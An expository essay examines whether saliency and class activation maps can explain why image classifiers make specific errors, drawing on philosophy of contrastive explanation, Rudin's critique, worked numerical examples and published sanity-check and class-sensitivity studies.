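# Whether saliency maps explain why a classifier makes a specific error

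## How image classifiers score classes and how saliency maps are made

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers (the weights) that training tunes on labelled examples. The weights have no obvious individual meaning, so inspecting them does not reveal why a picture got its label. A saliency map, or attribution map, is one attempt to explain the label. It gives each pixel or region of the image a number for its importance to the classifier's score for a chosen class. Software usually displays these numbers as a heatmap over the image.

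People want saliency maps in large part because classifiers make mistakes. In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, VGG-16, a network that distinguishes 1,000 classes, labelled a photograph of an octopus on the ocean floor "eel" with a probability of 70%. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes the common assumption that a reader who sees a heatmap beside each prediction will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image. Whether a map can help a reader notice this, or also explain why the octopus was labelled "eel", depends a good deal on what the map's values measure. Those values depend on how the network computes its scores.

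### From pixels to a label

A convolutional network receives a colour image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. It slides small filters across this grid. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid recording how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, so the patterns progress from edges and blobs to something more like parts of objects. Pooling steps make the grids coarser.

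Chapagai and colleagues give exact sizes for the network they trained on chest X-rays. A 320 × 320 image goes in, and the last convolutional block puts out 1,024 feature maps of 10 × 10 places each. The network averages each feature map over its hundred places, which leaves 1,024 numbers. A final linear layer then computes, for every class, a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, the bias. Write $A_k(u,v)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at place $(u,v)$, $H \times W$ for the number of places, and $w_{kc}$ for the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$. The raw score for class $c$ is then

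$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v)$$

This raw score is the logit. Where an image can have only one label, a function with the name softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier outputs the class with the highest score, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) write in *SmoothGrad*. An error therefore means that the predicted class's logit was higher than the true class's. The ratio of two classes' probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference between their logits, so the gap can be calculated from the probabilities. If the classifier gives "eel" 70%, no other class can have more than 30%, so the eel logit is higher than every other by at least $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

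The chest X-ray network converts each logit to a probability separately, because one patient can have several findings at once. The researchers then compare each probability with a threshold for that finding. An error is a probability on the wrong side of its threshold.

### Maps from gradients

Each saliency map is made for one target class. The user picks the class, which need not be the one the network predicted, so a photograph has as many maps as the network has classes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced a method that is still in use and described its output as specific to a given image and class.

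Their reasoning starts from a linear model. If a class score were just a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel counts. A deep network is nothing like linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. The recipe is to run the image through the network, take the logit of the target class, and compute its gradient with respect to the input in one backward pass. Each pixel has three colour values, so Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest of the three in absolute size:

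$$M_c(i,j) = \max_{\text{colour}} \left|\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_{ij,\text{colour}}}\right|$$

The plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in an input, not how much the input contributes to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input no importance, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

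Integrated gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up gradients along the whole way from a neutral baseline image $x'$, usually a black one, to the actual image $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise. In general, the values over all pixels sum to the score at the image minus the score at the baseline. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calls. A drawback is that the values depend on the baseline. A pixel that has the same value in both images gets exactly zero, so with a black baseline, the pixels of a black ball on a white background always get zero. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued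 that their method was the one natural choice among methods of this kind. Others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since argued for uniqueness from different sets of axioms.

Raw gradients are also noisy. Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient at a pixel can change sharply between images that look identical to humans. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps from about 50 copies of the image, each with random noise added. *Saliency Maps* compares the two methods on the octopus photograph, using the same network and target class, and reports that the plain gradient gave something like the afterimage of looking into the sun, while SmoothGrad mostly marked the animal.

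### Maps from covering things up

Another family of methods uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Occlusion, which dates back to Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the target class's score falls. LIME first divides the image into small patches of similar colour, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. A patch's weight in that model is its importance. Chapagai and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 altered copies of each X-ray.

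SHAP is based on an idea from economics for dividing a joint cost. It starts from the baseline, switches the features to their real values one by one, and credits each feature with the resulting change in score. The credit depends on the order of switching, so SHAP averages over orders. A 100 × 100 pixel image has 10,000 features and too many possible orders to try, so practical versions estimate the average from samples.

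All of these methods must fill the hidden parts with something, and the score may fall only because the training data contained no such images. It is also unclear what "importance" should mean. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero for both inputs and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ limits the result. Averaging each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs can be added gives each half the credit. In both cases the credits sum to the function's output of 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

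Every map described so far is a post hoc explanation, meaning a separate procedure produces it after training, for a model that wasn't designed to be interpretable. Designers constrain an inherently interpretable model so that people can directly read some of the steps leading to its output. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) gives linear models and decision trees as examples.

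### Class activation maps, and why they add up to the score

The most popular maps in image work come from the last feature maps instead of the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that a network which averages its feature maps and then applies a linear layer already contains a map for every class. One only has to apply the class's weights before averaging:

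$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}\,A_k(u,v)$$

For a photograph with the true label "dome", Zhou and colleagues drew class activation maps for the five highest-scoring classes. The map for "dome" marked the round upper part of the building, and the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part. Maps for different classes are not always this easy to tell apart.

Averaging and weighting are both linear, so their order makes no difference, and an exact identity follows. Sum the map over all places, compare it with the formula for the logit, and the result is

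$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

The map's values add up to the number of positions in the map multiplied by the difference between the logit and its bias. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero and used a sum over positions where others use an average, so the values in their map add up to the score.

Suppose a network has two feature maps with four positions each. One map responds to rows of windows and the other to curved roofs, and all biases are zero. The class "palace" has weight 1 for windows and −0.5 for curved roofs. The class "dome" has weight 0 for windows and 1 for curved roofs.

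| Place | Windows | Curved roof | Map for "palace" | Map for "dome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Upper right | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Lower left | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Lower right | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum | 12 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Dividing the map totals, 9 for "palace" and 6 for "dome", by the four places gives logits of 2.25 and 1.5, so the classifier chooses "palace". If the photograph shows a dome, this is an error, and it follows entirely from the difference between the two maps' totals.

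A class activation map distributes the class score across locations in the image. Chapagai and colleagues call it a rearrangement of evidence that the class score already summarises, and stress that it is not an independent measurement of the decision. The map adds the location of that evidence, which the class score alone cannot provide, since two maps with the same total can place the evidence in quite different parts of the image.

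Grad-CAM extends the method to networks with other final layers. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM*, replace the weights, which many networks do not have in this form, with the average gradient of the target class's logit with respect to each feature map, and then set negative values to zero:

$$\alpha_{kc} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(u,v)}, \qquad L_c(u,v) = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_{kc}\,A_k(u,v)\Big)$$

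When the network ends in averaging and a linear layer, the gradient is $w_{kc}/HW$ at every position, and Grad-CAM is the positive part of the class activation map divided by a constant. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight X-rays. After they corrected for the constant, the two maps agreed to within about 0.000015, against a peak map value of 31.25. The identity with the logit holds only for the full map, including its negative values, and only for this architecture. It fails for VGG-16, which has further layers after its feature maps, and for the vision transformer that Chapagai and colleagues tested, which cuts the image into 400 patches and computes its scores from one extra summary vector.

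Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. When a 10 × 10 map is stretched over the X-ray, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels.

### What the display throws away

Software converts a saliency map's raw numbers to colours before people view it, and the conversion discards information that would matter to someone asking about an error.

Negative values are usually dropped first. Selvaraju and colleagues drop them because they want only the features that raise the target class's score, and they report that maps locate objects less well when negatives are kept. In the palace example, the curved roof took 3 off the total for "palace", but this step leaves the roof blank, as if the network had found nothing there. Dropping negatives does not always lose useful information. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) compared attributions from four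 image-and-text models with where people look. A consistent effect appeared in all four models when negatives were set to zero, but none appeared with the raw values, so the finding depended on a display setting. For that task, the negative values were apparently mostly noise.

The map is then rescaled. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) describes the two usual methods: set negative values to zero and divide by the map's maximum, or stretch the map so that its minimum becomes 0 and its maximum 1. In the example, the first method turns "palace" into 0, 0, 1, 0.5 and "dome" into 1, 0.5, 0, 0. The two maps are now equally bright and don't show which class scored higher. The second method produces a bright spot even in a map whose values are all close to zero. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which makes maps for visual concepts, found that this kind of rescaling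 substantially raised the activation on images that did not contain the concept.

Kim and colleagues add another case. Suppose the network adds 2 to every class at every place. All logits rise by 2, so the model outputs the same probabilities as before. Yet the "dome" map becomes 6, 4, 2, 2, and after division by its maximum, the lower part of the building, which used to be dark, appears at a third of full strength. Stretching the map from minimum to maximum removes this problem, but the case still suggests caution about reading a dark area as one the network ignored. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) gives a further reason for caution, reporting that many methods assigned scores above zero to inputs that carried no information about the class.

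The other common choice is to take absolute values, as the original plain-gradient formula does. This merges evidence for the class with evidence against it. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values made clearer maps for ordinary photographs, possibly because the sign of the gradient there depends on context. For example, a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give opposite gradients. Smilkov and colleagues also cap the top 1% of values, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise turn the rest of the map black. *Expresso-AI* (2026), a paper on diagnosing depression from video, still lists positive, negative, signed and absolute versions of the same attributions as options, and shows the absolute one.

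Processing choices such as taking absolute values have changed a published conclusion. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues reported that saliency maps barely changed when they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, which would mean that the maps depended little on what the network had learned. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) reran the test for integrated gradients on images of handwritten digits. Adebayo and colleagues had taken absolute values before comparing how the trained and randomized networks' maps ranked the pixels, and the correlation was close to 1. With the signs kept, it fell to 0. Much of the agreement came from the black background, which covers about 80% of each image and gets zero attribution from any network when the baseline is black. Sundararajan and Taly conclude only that this test had not shown the maps to be untrustworthy. They also point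 out that the sum of the attributions shrank towards zero as the weights became random, which showed that the network's score for the digit had collapsed, and that rescaling each map to its own range had hidden this.

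## What an explanation of an error must supply, and the argument that location is not enough

When VGG-16 labelled the octopus "eel", a person could ask why it chose "eel", or why it chose "eel" rather than "octopus". Philosophers of explanation treat these as different questions, and a classifier's arithmetic shows why, although a saliency map for "eel" looks like an answer to both.

### Why this label rather than that one

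The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, observes that people can need different explanations of the same event. An Indian farmer may explain a famine by the drought, while someone at the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right, because they compare the famine with different things. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why it came to India rather than to other countries. Lipton calls the alternative that did not happen the foil. A cause that explains an event relative to one foil may not explain it relative to another.

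For a classifier's error, the obvious foil is the true class. The palace example from the previous section shows how the explanation depends on this choice. Averaged over the four places, the window feature is 3 and the curved-roof feature is 1.5. The windows put "palace" ahead of "dome" by 3, and the curved roof reduces that lead by 2.25, leaving the 0.75 that decided the label. Suppose we add a class "office block", with weight 1 for windows and −1 for curved roofs. Its logit is 1.5, so "palace" also leads it by 0.75. Both classes weight windows equally, so this lead comes entirely from the curved roof, which counts less against "palace" than against "office block". The map for "palace" is the same in both cases, and once the software drops negative values, it shows only the windows.

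An explanation of why a classifier answered "eel" may not explain why it didn't answer "octopus", even though a classifier of this kind gives only one label per image. Lipton rejects the view that explaining one outcome also explains why any incompatible outcome did not occur, which he calls the exclusion model. Under that model, anything that explained why Johnson beat Christie in a race would also explain why Johnson beat Williams. But if the race took place at high altitude and only Johnson and Williams run well there, the altitude explains only the win over Christie.

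Lipton proposes instead that an explanation must cite a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. For example, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this choice, as long as Oxford sent none. His good friends at Monash don't explain it, because he had good friends at Oxford too. Lipton admits that this account is unfinished. Among other things, it leaves open how to treat differences that work against each other. In a network that ends in a weighted sum, we can at least add them up at the last layer, as with the 3 and the 2.25 above.

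*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) applies the distinction to image classifiers. In one example, the network correctly labels a photograph of a spoonbill, a wading bird. For the question "Why spoonbill?", Grad-CAM highlights the bird's body. For "Why spoonbill rather than flamingo?", the relevant part is the neck, because flamingos have a longer, S-shaped one. Not every foil changes the answer this much. For a dog that the network labels "bull-mastiff", the contrasts with "golf ball" and "minibus" both highlight the face, and only a similar class such as "boxer" singles out the snout.

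### Three requirements

An explanation of an error has to show why the model predicted the wrong class rather than the true one. It also has to identify which features the model used, such as a colour, shape or texture, and whether each counted for or against each class. Finally, it has to be faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the model computed.

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes an explanation that looks good but is unfaithful. COMPAS is a proprietary program that the US justice system uses to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can reproduce fairly well the scores of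 a program that does not. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race.

Rudin also claims, more generally, that every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since a completely faithful one would be the model itself. This seems right for a substitute model, which has to imitate the original on every input, but it fits saliency maps less well. A class activation map adds up exactly to the logit (apart from the bias), so what it shows is accurate, and the problem is how much it leaves out. Conversely, an explanation such as "the long curve of the arms raised 'eel' more than 'octopus'" names a feature and addresses the contrast between the two classes, but it may be false.

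### Five kinds of error, and whether a location could be the reason

How much a location can explain depends on what went wrong. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, inspected 1,000 images that a classifier had mislabelled from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and sorted the errors into five kinds. They drew two random sets of 200 errors to test whether maps help people guess the classifier's wrong label. Adding the counts from both sets gives a rough idea of how common each kind is.

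| Kind of error | What happens | Images out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of an object | The label fits one part: a restaurant's dome resembles the canopy of a rickshaw | 98 |
| Another object | The label fits something else in the picture | 53 |
| Similar appearance | The predicted and true classes look alike | 187 |
| Learned correlation | The label fits the setting: a bathroom with no curtain becomes "shower curtain" | 45 |
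| Wrong reference label | The label that counts as correct is itself wrong | 17 |

The sorting is partly guesswork. Shen and Huang judged the images by eye, and they write only that the rickshaw error "might" come from the dome. An image they filed under similar appearance could have been misclassified because of something in the background that nobody noticed.

Location explains an error best when the picture contains another object. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a method that searches for the smallest set of pixels sufficient for a model to recognise a class. On a photograph of an ice-cream sundae with chocolate drizzle, where the model recognised two classes with similar confidence, changing only the target class produced two visibly different regions. If the reference label is one of these classes and the classifier answers with the other, a map highlighting the other object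 explains nearly everything except why the classifier chose that object. Both classes had their own evidence, and two rescaled maps do not show which had more. In practice few people would ask for that further explanation, since both labels are true of the photograph.

A location can also be a very good clue to a learned correlation. *Seeing Why* (2026), a paper on quantum and optical image classifiers, describes a model whose evidence for "leopard" ran along the top edge of the picture. The leopard photographs had a dark top row, with a mean brightness of 50, against 150 for the other classes. For leopards, a median of 89% of the net evidence lay in a border two pixels wide that covered 23% of the area. When the researchers filled the border with each picture's average value, accuracy on leopards fell to 10%, and overall accuracy fell from 62% to 47%. The map showed where the cue was, the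 brightness measurements showed what it was, and the altered pictures showed that the model relied on the border. It helped a great deal that the cue had a distinct location, well away from the animal, which a spurious cue such as a colour cast over the whole photograph would not have.

When part of an object causes an error, the location of that part is perhaps half of the reason. A saliency map that highlights the dome suggests that the rest of the restaurant had little effect on the classification, but the viewer has to add that the dome resembles a rickshaw's canopy.

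Errors between classes that look alike are the largest group, and location explains them least. In *BarkNet-Lite*, Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise 20 tree species in Bangladesh from photographs of bark. It made 88 errors on 2,149 test images. The most frequent error, made on 10 of the 104 lychee images, was to label lychee bark as *Monoon longifolium*, another tree with smooth, dark grey-brown bark. In the misclassified images they show, the Grad-CAM maps for the true and predicted species fall on the same patch of bark. Ali and colleagues conclude that the failures are "of discrimination, not attention". The maps did give them evidence that the network relied on the trunk and not on the foliage or sky behind it. But the features that made one species outscore the other lay inside the patch, and a 7 × 7 map is too coarse to show individual cracks in the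 bark. The contrast was also often close, with the true species ranked second in roughly three quarters of the errors.

When the reference label is wrong, the answer counts as an error because of a labelling mistake, not because of any part of the image, although a map may draw a reader's eye to the object that the classifier named correctly. Wrong labels and similar appearance together account for 204 of the 400 images, so location could not be the main reason for the error in about half of the sample.

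### Rudin's argument

The best-known argument against saliency maps as explanations is in Rudin's paper. Rudin mainly recommends building interpretable models instead, and disputes that they must be less accurate. The paper's central figure shows a photograph of a Siberian husky and two attention maps. One map is supposed to show the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", but they look essentially the same.

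The argument is that a saliency map shows which part of an image the network uses, but not how the network uses it. The maps for several classes may be nearly identical. If the maps for "husky" and "flute" look nearly the same, they can't explain why the network predicted one rather than the other. Readers seldom notice this because researchers tend to show only the map for the correct class when demonstrating their methods. Rudin adds that the maps could be identical even if the model was always wrong.

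People who work on saliency maps largely accept the point about where and how. One of the main hypotheses of *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) is that attribution methods leave people to guess which features a model detects at the marked place. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), which extends a standard way of making such maps, gives the example of a woodpecker that a network labelled "Northern Flicker". The map marks the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether their colour, their shape or both were decisive. The paper also found that maps for birds almost always point to the head or upper body, whichever species the network names.

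A class activation map contains more than locations before the software processes it. The −2 on the palace's roof means that something there counted against "palace", and by how much, so "where, not how" describes the usual heatmap better than it describes the numbers behind it. Rudin grants that a map can help to determine which part of an image the classifier omits, but this may be too generous, since a dark region is not necessarily one that the network ignored.

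The evidence that maps for different classes look alike is much weaker. It consists of one photograph, whose caption identifies neither the network nor the method that produced the maps. Rudin first writes that maps for several classes "could be" essentially the same, and later that this would happen often, because saliency maps tend to highlight edges. How often it happens is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between methods and images. Zhou and colleagues' maps for "dome" and "palace" marked different parts of one building. *Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) shows clearly distinct maps for "barn", "Alps" and "ox" in one landscape. Rescaling may also have hidden a large gap between the scores for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

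If the maps do match, Rudin's conclusion follows, at least for errors. Something that is the same for both classes can't explain why the network chose one over the other, just as having friends at both universities can't explain why Lewis chose Monash. The argument is weaker for the plain question "Why husky?", because the dog's face may well be one cause of the husky score, as friends at Monash were one cause of Lewis's going there. Even maps that differ may fail to explain an error, because a difference in location doesn't show which features the network detected at each place.

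The complaint about showing only the correct class's map also applies to errors when only the predicted class's map is shown. A related practice is to compare the map with one from a different image. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) does this with handwritten digits. For a 4 that the network labelled correctly, the map is bright on the vertical stem and the cross-bar. For a misclassified digit the bright areas shift, and the paper calls this a "smoking gun" for the error. Comparing two cases can reveal a cause, and Lipton likens it to a controlled experiment, in which one looks for the single difference between two otherwise similar cases. But two handwritten digits differ in many strokes at once, and a map may shift simply because the ink is somewhere else. Comparing the wrong class's map with the true class's map for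 the same image would be better controlled.

### What a viewer can see in the marked region

A defender of saliency maps can reply that viewers also see the pixels at the marked location and can often tell what they resemble. The clearest examples come from Poly-CAM, which makes sharper maps than Grad-CAM by combining a network's coarse late layers with its finer early ones. Englebert and colleagues used it on images that VGG-16 had misclassified, blacked out everything the map did not mark, and enlarged what was left. In one image that VGG-16 had labelled "strawberry", the remaining patch does look like a strawberry. In another, a compass labelled "chainsaw", they report that typical features of a chainsaw are visible.

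Saliency maps do seem to make some errors understandable, and Rudin's argument barely allows for this. A reader who sees the strawberry-like patch learns its position and also gets a plausible idea of what the network responded to, which they can then test.

The examples are favourable, though. Englebert and colleagues chose errors in which the predicted class was neither similar to the true class (as when a golden retriever is labelled a Labrador) nor that of another object in the picture. This excludes confusions between similar-looking classes, which were the most common kind of error in Shen and Huang's sample and are the kind that a location helps least to explain. Anyone who looks at the patch also knows that the answer was "strawberry", and the mask has removed the surroundings that would make the patch look like something else. The figure includes no map for the true class, so the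 same patch may also have supported the right answer.

A person and a network may also respond to different things in the same patch. In *Seeing Why*, the classifier labelled a yellow biplane "leopard", and the map highlighted a round marking and the dark undercarriage. *Seeing Why* reasonably describes this area as a spotted yellow-and-black texture, but the map would look the same if the model had responded to the yellow alone, or to dark shapes on any bright background. Running the classifier on a grey copy of the photograph would help separate these possibilities.

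### Two models with the same map

Suppose two models both label a photograph of a Shiba Inu "fox". The dog is reddish, with upright, pointed ears. The first model has a feature map that responds to pointed ears. The second has one that responds to reddish ears of any shape. Each model also has a feature map that responds to a dog's muzzle.

The photograph in this example has four places, with the ears at the upper left and the muzzle at the lower left. In both models, the ear feature has the value 8 and counts only towards "fox", and the muzzle feature has the value 4 and counts only towards "dog". All weights are 1 and there are no biases. The class activation map for "fox" is therefore 8 at the upper left, the map for "dog" is 4 at the lower left, and both are 0 elsewhere. Averaging each map over the four places gives logits of 2 for "fox" and 1 for "dog". If these are the only classes,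 both models give "fox" a probability of 73%.

The two models have identical maps, scores and probabilities. Subtracting the "dog" map from the "fox" map does not distinguish them either, so mapping the contrast between the classes does not by itself reveal what a model used. Yet the errors have different causes. Painting the ears black reduces the second model's ear feature to 0 and changes its answer to "dog", while the first model still answers "fox". Folding the ears down changes only the first model's answer. To correct the errors, the first model needs training photographs of dogs with pointed ears, and the second needs photographs of reddish dogs. Someone with only the maps could not tell which repair a model needed.

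This example is clearest for coarse maps such as Grad-CAM, and for occlusion, where covering the ears lowers the "fox" score by the same amount in both models. A pixel-level map might distinguish the models better. The shape model's gradient would probably concentrate along the outline of the ear, while the colour model's would spread over its surface. The colour model's gradient would also differ between the red, green and blue values of a pixel, although the plain-gradient map loses this difference by keeping only one value per pixel.

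Achtibat and colleagues report a similar case in a real network that estimates people's ages from photographs. The maps marked the eye region in three faces that the network had put in three different age groups. The researchers then split the relevance by internal feature and looked up other images in which each feature had mattered most. For the group aged 3 to 7, the features appeared to be large irises and round eyes. For ages 25 to 32, they appeared to be more visible whites and more distinct eyebrows, and for people over 60, heavy wrinkles, pronounced tear sacs and a large nose. These descriptions are the researchers' interpretations of the example images, so some guessing remains, but the guesses are now about features rather than locations.

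## Do maps for different classes mark the same regions?

Rudin's husky and flute maps came from a single photograph. Finding out how often maps for different classes coincide requires keeping the image and model fixed, changing the target class, and measuring how much the map changes. This amount of change is called class sensitivity. A method with no class sensitivity would produce the same map of the octopus photograph for "eel" as for "octopus".

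The best-known tests of saliency maps change something else. They keep the image and the target class fixed and alter the model's weights.

### Changing the weights instead of the class

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, start from the requirement that a map meant to help people debug a model should change when the model changes. An edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in brightness, cannot meet this requirement because it uses no model. Yet its output closely resembles some popular saliency maps.

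In the weight test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back until every layer was random. At each stage they compared the new map with the original. They also randomised individual layers while leaving the others trained. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, they contain no information about how images relate to labels.

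Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back, which produces crisp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies such a picture by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the map's values, as in Sundararajan and Taly's rerun with digits. The outline of a junco, a small bird, was still recognisable by eye after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers.

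In a network that ends in a weighted sum, each class has its own set of final weights, so a saliency method that ignores those weights can't tell classes apart. Randomising the last layer tests whether a method responds to these weights. Grad-CAM can pass this test and still produce nearly the same map for two breeds of dog, because the two trained classes may put similar weights on the same features, whereas random weights have no relation to the image.

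### How much the randomisation tests prove

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can decide the outcome of a sanity check. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network's map should mark it, and a random network's map may well mark it too. Similarity between the two maps is then weak evidence about the method.

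Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which only part of the picture matters. In one, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the picture from the espresso's group. The network reached about 77% accuracy. The Guided Backpropagation map marked both pictures for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Guided Backpropagation therefore passed on this task, as did the plain gradient, so they see no reason in these tests to prefer one to the other.

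This does not show that Guided Backpropagation is class-sensitive. "Baboon" was never a correct answer in this task, so the experiment compared two models, not two classes. Training may also have changed the network's early layers, and a map can depend on those without depending on the last layer.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise how the weight test compares maps. One common measure is structural similarity (SSIM), which is close to 1 when two maps have similar local patterns. Binder and colleagues prove that random noise gets close to the best possible score in the test, because two noisy maps have no pattern in common. Plain gradients are noisy, which helps them pass.

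Randomising the upper layers also preserves much of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the grass matter. Strong responses also tend to stay important. A theorem in the paper covers a neuron with random weights that receives two equally large groups of activations, one at least five times as strong as the other. The chance that the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong one is at most about 6%. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When the researchers randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the old ones. A faithful map should then stay similar too, but the test would penalise it for that.

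Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation did much better on this measure than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, though both had beaten it in the weight test. They conclude that the weight test can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

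That seems the right use for it, and both sets of critics accept that a map should depend on the model. Researchers still run the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends them to programs that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a vision transformer. The second paper finds little similarity between the maps before and after the weights are randomised, and takes this as a sign that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because maps of random noise would also differ.

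Researchers still disagree about the methods that failed these checks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the failure as a common fault of methods that change the rules of backpropagation. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that people have misread the maps these methods produce, and that the maps represent the input information used in a decision rather than scores for the inputs. If so, such a map might show what information went into an error, but not which class that information favoured.

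### Comparing the two highest-scoring classes

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested class sensitivity directly. They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and kept those that the network labelled correctly. For each image they made one map for the highest-scoring class and one for the runner-up, and selected the 5% of pixels with the highest values in each. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two selections, the overlap is

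$$F = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{|T_1|}$$

Two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by 5% on average. The researchers set the threshold at 50%, which they call lenient, and used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test with the null hypothesis that the median overlap is 50% or more. The test subtracts 50% from each image's overlap, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the negative ones outweigh the positive ones. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a pass, meaning the method gave the two classes distinct maps. A p-value near 1 means the overlaps were mostly above the threshold.

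The table gives the p-values for Grad-CAM and four variants that weight the feature maps differently. All the networks were trained on ImageNet.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, final normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | < 0.0001 | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
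| LayerCAM | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM fails on ResNet, VGG and ConvNeXt and passes on DenseNet. Its failure on ConvNeXt is less decisive, and the median overlap there may be close to 50%. Score-CAM does best of the five, but Williamson and colleagues describe its maps as often "visually identical or absent". An absent map has no meaningful top 5%, so some of Score-CAM's low overlaps may come from missing maps rather than different evidence. Their own method, CASE, passes on every network. It removes what the target class shares with the classes the model confuses it with.

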